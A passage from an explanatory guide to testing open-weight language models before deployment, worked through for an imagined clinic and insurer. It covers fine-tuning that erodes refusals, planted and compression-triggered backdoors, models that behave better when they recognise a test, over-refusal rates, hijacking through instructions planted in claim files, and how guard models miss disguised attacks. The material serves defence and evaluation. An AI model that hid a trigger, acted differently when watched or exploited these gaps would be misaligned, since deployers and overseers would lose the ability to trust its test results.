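As the prompts became more detailed, *c* fell from 0.506 to 0.363, while *d′* rose only from 2.36 to 2.41, a difference that chance could explain. For a model with these average values, refusals would rise from 75% to 80% of harmful requests and from 4.6% to 5.8% of harmless ones. If the clinic gets 1,000 questions a week and five are harmful, the more detailed prompt would stop about one extra harmful question every four weeks and turn away about 12 more harmless ones every week. The estimate for harmless questions is probably too high, since many of the harmless requests in the test were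 chosen because they look dangerous. The labels are also imperfect, as a human who checked 105 agreed with 72.

System prompts can encourage clarifying questions as well as refusals. Prompts that told the models to resolve ambiguity raised the share of responses asking for clarification from 32.3% to 47.4%. When a patient asks something ambiguous about tablets, a clarifying question may be better than either an answer or a refusal.

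### Sampling settings and reasoning mode

The main sampling setting is temperature, and higher values make a model's output more random. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models, five times at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received different verdicts across the 20 attempts, such as a refusal on one and partial help on another. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests whose verdict changed between repeats rose from 5.1% at the lowest temperature to 23.6% at the highest.

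A test that asks each question once at temperature zero can miss answers that patients would see at a higher setting. But higher temperatures did not make the models more harmful overall. Full compliance was lowest at the highest temperature, possibly because the answers were less coherent. Much of the instability came from requests for copyrighted text, and none came from the 15 self-harm requests. That is a small sample, but temperature is probably less of a concern for the clinic than compression or a wrong template.

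Many newer models also let the deployer choose how long they reason before answering, and the effect on refusals is hard to predict. A model that reasons longer might recognize a disguised request as harmful, or it might produce the harmful material in the reasoning itself. A clinic that turned GLM-5.2's reasoning down from the maximum to give patients faster replies would be using a setting that CAISI did not test.

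### Language and retrieved documents

A model trained on few refusals in a language may refuse less reliably in that language. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed, 2026) cites earlier research in which attacks in languages with little training data got past safeguards up to 79% of the time. That figure is more a warning than an estimate for current models, and it is weak evidence about French, which has plenty of training data.

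The result can also depend on the wording within a single language. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) turned the requests in HarmBench into 173,743 variants in 60 languages. Paraphrasing lowered the overall attack success rate for six of the seven models tested, although it had raised the rate on another set of requests. The clinic should therefore ask each of its French questions in several wordings.

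The clinic may also want the chatbot to answer from its own leaflets. This is usually done with retrieval, in which a program searches the documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. The model then needs a further guardrail to make it stick to what the passages say. Alotaibi and colleagues tested whether models do this by asking questions built on false premises and having panels of language models grade the answers. A patient might ask, "Since the leaflet says this is safe with alcohol, how much can I drink?" when the leaflet says the opposite. Such manipulative questions raised the rate of unfaithful answers by up to 7.9% in the question-answering tests. The models did worse in Arabic than in English. Limiting the length of the answers reduced unfaithfulness by up to 30%.

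Harmless documents might also affect refusals. A leaflet about overdoses could make a dangerous question look like a routine request for information. Gupta and Tanwisuth leave open whether their findings hold when the prompt contains retrieved text or tool output. The engineer can test this by asking the same harmful questions with and without the leaflets.

### Tools

When a chat model is connected to tools and used as an agent, it works through a series of steps instead of writing one reply, and many of those steps look harmless on their own. If the model learned to refuse mainly from single harmful requests, it may not refuse when the steps are harmful only in combination.

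CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious chat requests but no exploit tasks fits this explanation, though the requests and tasks differed in wording as well as in tools. A tester could separate the two effects by giving the model the same request twice, once as a question and once as a job to carry out. At the clinic, the tester might ask the chatbot how to see another patient's appointments, then ask it to look them up in the fake appointment system.

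### Why harmless training can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning is further training on new examples, which adjusts the model's weights to make the example answers more likely. The clinic might fine-tune a model on past conversations to make it answer in the style of the clinic's nurses. If all the examples are helpful answers to harmless questions, the training doesn't reward the model for continuing to refuse harmful ones.

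Refusals are particularly easy to disrupt because they depend heavily on the first few words of a reply, according to research that Kaya cites. A model that has just learned to begin every answer helpfully may begin its reply to a harmful request the same way and then go on to comply.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues warned in the title of a 2023 paper that fine-tuning compromises safety "even when users do not intend to". *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites this and later work for the finding that as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken a model's safety. Screening the examples for toxic content does not help, because they contain none.

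Newer research shows that the choice of training examples greatly affects how much fine-tuning weakens a model's safety. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers weakened a model's safety by training it on harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in its internal calculations. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), harmless recordings selected in a similar way raised jailbreak success from below 10% to as much as 87%. Data that isn't deliberately selected should usually do less damage, but the clinic's data may also resemble harmful data. For example, a nurse's answer about the maximum safe dose of a medicine is harmless but closely resembles an answer about a dangerous dose.

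### One derivative and its original's card

Budathoki and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma-2-2B on a public set of about 15,000 harmless instructions and answers. They used four consumer graphics cards and a common method that trains only a small set of added weights. Many derivative models on Hugging Face were made in a similar way.

Suppose the original's card had contained the researchers' own measurements, and the person who published the derivative had copied the card unchanged.

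| Statement in the original's card | Is it true of the derivative? |
|---|---|
| The model has about 2 billion parameters | Yes |
| Use this chat template | Yes |
| Attack success on SORRY-Bench is 16.0% | No, it is 53.2% |
| Attack success on HarmBench is 11.6% | Nearly, it is 13.3% |
| The average score for following instructions is 22.4 | No, it is 30.1, which is better |
| The list of training data is complete | No, it omits the new instructions |
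| The over-refusal rate is as stated | Unknown until someone tests it |

SORRY-Bench is another public set of requests that a model might be expected to refuse. Someone who tested the derivative only with HarmBench would have thought its guardrails were nearly intact, even though its success rate on SORRY-Bench had more than tripled. The two tests use different requests and different graders, and either could explain the gap. The derivative's instruction-following score improved, which would also have been reassuring.

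The damage depended on training details that few people would think to record in a model card. Training Gemma partly to imitate a larger model's answers, using the chat template, raised attack success on SORRY-Bench to 51.4%. With the same instructions but no template during training, it rose only to 19.2%. The other model families were less affected on SORRY-Bench, but plain fine-tuning with the template raised attack success on HarmBench from 12.2% to 22.5% for Llama and from 17.7% to 31.9% for Qwen.

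Chae and colleagues note that DeepSeek's distilled models, which DeepSeek made by further training other companies' models, are covered by both the MIT licence and the original model's licence. A deployer can therefore be bound by the original developer's restrictions even if the distilled model no longer refuses the requests that the original refused in testing.

### Behaviour that ordinary tests are unlikely to find

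Someone who trains a model can plant a hidden trigger, a word or phrase that switches on harmful behaviour, and then set it off whenever they like. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. Suppose the trigger appears by chance in one conversation in 10,000. The engineer's 300 questions would have about a 3% chance of including it, but patients asking 1,000 questions a week would set it off about five times a year.

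Researchers have planted such triggers in their own experiments, and *Safety Offset Learning* lists them among the known ways to make a model unsafe through training. This is strong evidence that anyone who can train an open-weight model could plant one, but it doesn't show how many downloaded models contain one. The risk is probably greatest for a derivative from an unknown publisher, who has the opportunity to plant a trigger and little reputation to lose.

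Compression can act as the trigger. Many slightly different sets of weights round to the same 4-bit copy, so an original can look harmless while its compressed copy does not. Kaya cites two studies in which Egashira and colleagues built such models, one of them for the file format that many people use to run models at home. These too are demonstrations, not cases found in circulation.

Other faults appear only with certain topics and can arise without anyone planting them. CrowdStrike, a security company, reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 model was more likely to write insecure code when the prompt mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China, such as Tibet, even though they had no bearing on the programming task. This may be a side effect of training, since *Safety Offset Learning* also cites research in which training on a narrow task led to bad behaviour well outside it.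 CrowdStrike's finding is more direct evidence than the planted triggers provide, because the company tested a model that people were using. But it comes from one company and concerns a model that DeepSeek has since replaced.

A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would with patients. Test questions often contain clues, such as invented names or the stock phrasing of a public benchmark. Much of the published discussion concerns closed models, and there is little evidence that recognising a test makes open-weight models refuse more, so this possibility does not justify dismissing every good result. With open weights, the engineer can read the model's full reasoning and look for remarks that a question seems to be a test. Finding none would be only weak evidence that the model had not recognised the test, because the written reasoning may omit things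 that affect the answer.

### Testing the exact installation

A deployer can address much of this by testing the model exactly as patients will use it, with the same compressed file, template, system prompt, settings, documents and tools, and repeating the test after each change. It can discover that a 4-bit copy refuses less without knowing why. Such a test also covers the clinic's particular combination of choices. Three levels of compression, three system prompts and two languages make 18 possible installations, and outside testers are unlikely to have tried the one the clinic has chosen.

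The engineer should give the old and new installations the same questions and count how many verdicts changed in each direction. Suppose that 13 of her 300 questions went from a safe answer to a harmful one and three went the other way. If the change in installation had no real effect, each of the 16 would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. A single changed answer means very little, since one compressed copy of Llama in Kaya's study received a different verdict from the original on 11.5% of the jailbreak prompts without becoming clearly safer or more harmful overall.

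She should also compare each new installation with the first one the clinic approved, not just with the previous one. Five successive changes could each make the model worse by too little for 300 questions to detect, but together do serious damage. If she makes several changes at once and the result is bad, she will have to undo them one at a time to find the cause.

| Problem | Does testing the exact installation reveal it? |
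|---|---|
| Compression, template, system prompt or sampling settings | Yes, if the test is large enough |
| Refusals lost through fine-tuning | Yes, if the questions cover the harms that matter |
| Another language, new documents or new tools | Only for the languages, documents and tasks she tries |
| Harmful behaviour planted to appear after compression | Yes, if ordinary questions bring it out |
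| A secret trigger phrase | Only by luck |
| Answers that worsen on certain topics | Only for topics she thinks to compare |
| Recognition of tests | No, because the repeated test has the same clues |

To check whether the model gives worse answers on particular topics, the engineer can make the same request twice and change only the topic. For example, she might ask about the same medicine for patients of different religions and have a nurse compare the answers. She can't test every topic, so she should start with those that matter to the clinic's patients.

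Reducing the chance of installing a secret trigger is more useful than searching for one. She can download the weights from the original developer and make the 4-bit copy herself, instead of taking one from a stranger. That protects her from tampering by others, but not from a trigger in the developer's own release.

The possibility that the model recognizes tests is the hardest of these to rule out before launch. If a nurse who reads real conversations finds more harmful answers than the engineer predicted from the test, the model may have recognized the test, although a more common reason is probably that the test questions were easier than those real users ask.

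## Combining the evidence: one deployment worked through

Suppose an insurer that sells home and motor policies wants to put an open-weight model on its website as a customer assistant. It would answer questions about cover and tell logged-in customers how their claims are going. It would read policy booklets and customers' claim files, including letters from garages and other drivers in those files. The insurer expects 100,000 messages a month. The insurer, its candidate model and every figure about them are imaginary, but results attributed to named researchers and companies are real.

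### Listing the harms

The insurer needs its own list of harms, because general lists miss much of what matters in a regulated business. In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) drew up a list for investment firms and found that existing open-source guard models failed to detect most of the risks on it. They did not cover insurers, but noted that insurers might have risks of their own.

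One such risk is telling a customer that a policy covers flood damage when it doesn't. No general guard would flag that sentence. Specialised advice passes MLCommons' AILuminate test if the model adds a disclaimer, but Gehrmann and colleagues point out that a disclaimer may not satisfy the rules for firms that give such advice professionally.

The insurer chooses three harms to test: helping someone make a false claim, revealing another customer's details, and misstating what a policy covers.

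### A one-page reading of the card

The insurer's engineer reads the model card with the earlier questions about guardrail claims in mind. For each gap, the engineer either chooses a test or gives a reason for leaving it open.

| Guardrail | What the developer reports | Reading | What the insurer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 97% of direct requests, none about insurance | Tested and passed, for other harms | Writes requests about false claims |
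| Resisting jailbreaks | "Robust" in red-team tests, no figure | Tested and not reported | Runs 500 adaptive attacks |
| System message overrides user | 74% | Tested, too low | Enforces access rules in software |
| Resisting agent hijacking | Nothing | Not mentioned | Plants instructions in 300 fake claim files |
| Over-refusal | Nothing | Not mentioned | Asks 500 harmless questions |
| Accuracy about cover | Nothing | Not mentioned | Has claims staff check 300 answers |
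| Capability without refusals | Nothing | Not mentioned | Accepts as unknown |
| Hidden triggers | Nothing | Not mentioned | Accepts as unknown |

The engineer responds to the 74% by changing the design instead of running a test. If an instruction in the system message were the only protection for customers' records, about one attempt in four might defeat it. The engineer makes the lookup program fetch only the logged-in customer's file, with other people's details removed, so the model never receives other customers' records and no prompt can make it reveal them.

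The insurer doesn't need to test what the model can do without its refusals, because the weights are already public. It is less comfortable not knowing whether the model has hidden triggers, so it downloads the weights from the original developer and gives the assistant no power to change a claim or make a payment. A named manager accepts both unknowns in writing.

### The pass rule

The same manager signs the pass rule before anyone runs an attack. Otherwise, someone who has already paid for the servers might see a failure rate of 8% and decide that 10% had always been acceptable. The model passes if:

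- the 95% interval for successful false-claim attacks lies entirely below 5%
- none of the 300 hijacking attempts succeeds
- the 95% interval for harmless questions left unanswered lies entirely below 5%
- claims staff find no more than three wrong statements in 300 answers about cover.

If the model passes every test, the insurer adopts it as it is. If the model fails a test, the insurer may add safeguards and test once more. The insurer rejects the model if more than 20% of attacks succeed in the first round, or if the model fails any test in the second.

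The insurer sets a fairly generous limit on how often the model may help with false claims, because a fraudster can get the same help by running a copy at home. It tolerates no successful hijacking, since that could expose customer files that nobody outside the company has.

The engineer tests the exact installation that customers would use. No hijacking attempt succeeds, and claims staff find two wrong statements about cover. The model refuses 10 of the 500 harmless questions (2.0%; 95% interval 1.1% to 3.6%). But it helps with a false insurance claim in 40 of the 500 attacks (8.0%; 5.9% to 10.7%), so it fails that test and the insurer adds a guard model.

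### How a guard model works

A guard model is usually a small language model trained further on examples labelled safe or unsafe. The insurer's software sends it the customer's message, the assistant's answer, or both. The guard returns a label, often with a category of harm, and the software delivers the answer, blocks it or passes the conversation to staff.

A guard that reads only the message can stop a request before the assistant works on it, but it can't detect whether the assistant would have refused anyway. One that reads only the answer may miss that a harmless-looking list of dates and repair costs was written for a customer who asked for a believable false claim. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared Anthropic's earlier filters, which read messages and answers separately, with one that reads them together. Red-teamers found 13 serious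 weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the earlier system and two in 226,000 to the new one. That is about half the rate, though a rate based on two findings is uncertain.

Many guards learn a fixed set of categories, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads a policy the deployer writes, so the insurer could define a false claim in its own words. When OpenAI gave the larger version several policies at once, it labelled text correctly under all of them 46.3% of the time. This measure is strict because one wrong label makes the whole answer wrong. OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. The model can also be slow, so OpenAI runs smaller classifiers before a similar internal model, or has that model check some content afterwards. Checking afterwards can still catch a customer who keeps trying, though it can't stop the first harmful answer.

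### How well guard models detect new attacks

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. The best overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the 145 written for the study. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was only 6.5 percentage points less accurate on the new prompts than on the public ones.

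Scores on the new prompts, together with false alarms, would give the insurer a better comparison than the size of each guard's drop. Young recommends judging guards mainly by how well they generalise, but a small drop can come from a low starting score, as with Granite, which fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-1B scored highest on the new prompts, at 51.0%, but correctly passed only 64.1% of the harmless prompts in the full test.

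Qwen3Guard may have done worse on the new prompts because it had been trained on the public ones, or because the new ones were harder. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful aim as ordinary business or research, and some could be innocent, such as a question about database access from someone claiming to be a supplier. With only 145 prompts, the margin of error is about eight points, and the study covers only single messages in English. Even so, the guards got 96.8% of the business-style prompts wrong, which is worrying for an insurer because its fraudsters will sound like customers and garages.

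NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B answered harmful prompts instead of classifying them in 13.6% of its responses, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did so in 11.1%. The insurer can set its software to accept only the permitted labels and block everything else, but this could greatly change a guard's performance. Young reports that Granite classified 49.9% of harmful prompts correctly and let only 12.5% through, so most of the remaining verdicts were presumably unreadable. Blocking prompts with unreadable verdicts would stop about seven in eight harmful prompts, but also about a third of harmless ones.

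Results for newer guards are mixed too. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), Llama Guard 4 detected 54% of jailbreaks collected from real use and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts. The paper presents a competing system, which detected 87.5% and wrongly flagged 1.6%. PolyGuard-8B was one of the better balanced of the 18 guards in *TRACE* (2026), but it missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.11% of safe ones.

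The same guards can look too strict in one study and too lenient in another. Google's ShieldGemma models blocked far too much in *TRACE*. In Young's study, the two ShieldGemma models let through about 95% of harmless prompts but detected fewer than half of the harmful ones. Differences in the instructions given to the guards may partly explain this, since ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% across seven instruction templates. Published error rates are therefore enough to make a shortlist, but not to make the final choice.

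The insurer also needs to test the guard on its own assistant's answers. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that guards may judge a harmful answer harmless if it also contains refusal language.

### Testing the model and the guard together

The assistant fails on 40 of the 500 attacks, or 8%. When the engineer runs the guard on those 40 failures, it misses 12 of them, or 30%, so 8% × 30% = 2.4% of the attacks get through both. The guard's developer reports a miss rate of only 10%, but that is for ordinary harmful text. Using that rate here would give 0.8%, or four of the 500 attacks, which is a third of the actual figure.

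The 10% comes from text that nobody had disguised, whereas these 40 attacks had already deceived one model. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. If the assistant fails on a share *p*₁ of attacks and the guard on a share *p*₂ of the same attacks, the share that gets past both is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two kinds of failure. Multiplying the failure rates gives the right answer only when *ρ* is zero. Even if the guard missed 10% of all 500 attacks, a correlation of 0.2 would raise the joint failure rate from 0.8% to 2.4%.

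Replaying old attacks still doesn't test the guard against an attacker who adapts to it. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a chat model from 2023, and attacked the whole system. The guard model alone cut attack success from 74% to 3%. They then removed it and tested the other six together. Based on separate tests of the six, the expected success rate was 47%, but the measured rate was 57%.

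Separate tests also underestimated over-refusal. With all seven safeguards in place, 83 of 100 harmless questions went unanswered, compared with the 60 predicted from separate tests. In the other 23 cases, no safeguard had caused a refusal by itself. The test questions resembled harmful ones, so ordinary customers would get fewer refusals, but the interaction between safeguards could still cause some.

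Alotaibi and Ahmed studied only one set of safeguards, on two old models. Their results also depended on the attacker. The first attack method succeeded 3% of the time. When a language model rewrote its own attacks, 19% got past the guard, although it had far fewer tries.

The insurer's engineer therefore runs 500 new adaptive attacks on the assistant and guard together. Fourteen succeed (2.8%; 1.7% to 4.6%), and 15 of the 500 harmless questions go unanswered (3.0%; 1.8% to 4.9%). The results of the repeated hijacking and accuracy tests are also within their limits, so the combined system passes, though over-refusal is close to its limit.

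She records whether the guard or the assistant stopped each attack. In the text-based attacks in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), one guard made only 41% to 45% of the refusals, and the models behind it made the rest. An insurer that credited every refusal to the guard might replace its assistant with a less cautious one and expect just as many attacks to be stopped.

### False alarms among 100,000 messages

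The guard wrongly flagged five of the 15 harmless questions that went unanswered, a false alarm rate of 1% across all the harmless questions tested. If 10 of the month's 100,000 messages are harmful, the guard will wrongly flag about 1% of the other 99,990, or about 1,000 messages. Even if it catches all 10 harmful messages, about 99% of its flags will be false.

A much larger share of the same guard's flags would be correct where harmful messages are more common. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses an estimate that about 8% of queries to deployed models are malicious. At that rate, if the guard caught every harmful message in 100,000, it would flag 8,000 harmful messages and 920 harmless ones, so about 90% of its flags would be correct. To interpret a high figure like this, a buyer needs to know what share of the test messages were harmful.

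If the assistant would have helped with 8% of the ten harmful messages, the guard prevents less than one harmful answer a month and turns away about 1,000 customers. That makes automatic blocking hard for the insurer to justify, though the comparison would change if one determined attacker sent hundreds of messages.

The insurer decides to hold flagged answers and pass the conversations to staff. Reviewing 1,000 referrals a month at two minutes each takes about 33 hours. The pass rule counts a referral as an unanswered question, because leaving referrals out can make a filter look much better than it is. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026), the false alarm rate for the same run was 11.70% or 1.51%, depending on how the researcher counted referrals. The system tested sent 68.5% of all traffic to a reviewer. At that rate, the insurer would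 have 68,500 messages to review a month.

Making the guard less sensitive would reduce the workload. Suppose a new setting cut false alarms to 100 a month but missed 60% of the assistant's failures instead of 30%. Then 4.8% of the original attacks would get through, with the upper end of the interval at 7.0%, so the system would fail.

Two guards in sequence may offer a better compromise. In one of Anthropic's designs, a lightweight classifier reads everything and passes about 10% of traffic to a stronger one. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final two-stage system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the earlier filters. The earlier filters also raised computing costs by 23.7%, according to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*. At 0.05%, the insurer would get only 50 flags a month, but Anthropic's filter looks for help with chemical,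 biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which customers' ordinary questions have little to do with. A filter for false claims would probably flag more.

### The decision, and what the insurer must supply

The insurer adopts the model with the guard and staff referrals. For the first month, it offers the assistant to a tenth of logged-in customers and accepts only text. If the second test had gone badly, the insurer could have considered a simpler tool that finds passages in policy booklets, or a vendor's hosted service.

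Because it runs the model itself, the insurer also has to provide:

- **Logs.** The software stores each message, answer and guard verdict with the version of every component, and deletes them after a fixed period.
- **Monitoring.** Staff read a random sample of unflagged conversations as well as the flagged ones, since the guard can't point out its own misses.
- **A way to report failures.** Customers get a button under each answer, and outside researchers get an address that a named employee checks daily.
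- **An off switch.** Someone on duty at any hour can turn the assistant off without asking permission, and customers then see a phone number. The team practises this before launch.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) shows why monitoring has to continue after launch. The security company Sangfor deployed a guard model on 30 March 2026 and monitored until June for threats it missed. The researchers selected six of these threats, three new jailbreak techniques and three harmful subjects the guard had not covered, and trained a new version of the guard for each.

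### When to test again

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model file, template, system prompt or settings | Everything |
| Guard's version, policy or sensitivity | Joint attacks and harmless questions |
| Photos allowed | Joint attacks with text inside images |
| New tool, such as one that approves payments | Hijacking, under a stricter pass rule |
| New language | Everything, in that language |
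| Access without a login | Attacks, with more attempts |
| Someone publishes a jailbreak for the model or guard | That attack first, then variations on it |
| Staff find a new kind of failure | New questions of the same kind |

An insurer could easily overlook the change to photos, since asking customers for pictures of the damage seems harmless. Zhang and colleagues found that one text-only guard blocked all 100 harmful requests sent as text but none of the same requests sent as images, because it never received the images. A guard that could read images blocked 99 of the 100 in each form.

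After replacing the assistant, the engineer should test the new one with and without the guard. In *ChannelGuard* (2026), two models looked equally safe against attacks through tools and memory when a defence was in place, but behaved differently without it.

### If the insurer wanted to publish the weights

Suppose the insurer fine-tunes its model on old customer conversations and considers publishing the new model for other insurers. It could learn very little from the 2.8%, because downloaders could leave out the guard. It would need a worst-case test that compares the new model with the original, which is already public.

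OpenAI faced a similar question with gpt-oss-safeguard, a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss. It decided that its earlier worst-case tests still applied because the new training used no additional biological or cybersecurity data. That is a reasonable argument about dangerous knowledge, but fine-tuning can change refusals without such data. In difficult conversations where users expressed an intention to harm themselves, the larger safeguard model answered safely 86.4% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the original. OpenAI does not intend the safeguard model for chat, but someone who downloads it could use it that way.

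The insurer could not use OpenAI's argument anyway, because the developer of its model has published no worst-case test. The fine-tuned model might also reproduce customers' details from the training conversations, and the insurer could never take those details back once the model was public. That risk alone may be reason enough not to publish the model.

### If a small team has only a few hours

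A broker with two employees who can't run 500 adaptive attacks can spend the first hour reading the model card and any independent results, and the second limiting what the assistant can do. If the assistant has no customer records, no tools and no documents except the broker's own booklets, it can't disclose a claim file or follow an instruction hidden in a letter.

The team can use the remaining time to test for one serious harm on the exact installation, including the guard. As in the clinic's case, 59 varied questions without a failure would rule out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would still fail at least one question about 45% of the time, so a single failure doesn't prove that the model is bad. But a team with no time to investigate the failure shouldn't launch the model.

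The broker also needs someone to read conversations and turn the assistant off when something goes wrong. If neither employee can do that, a hosted service is probably the better choice, even if its model refuses no more reliably than the open-weight one.
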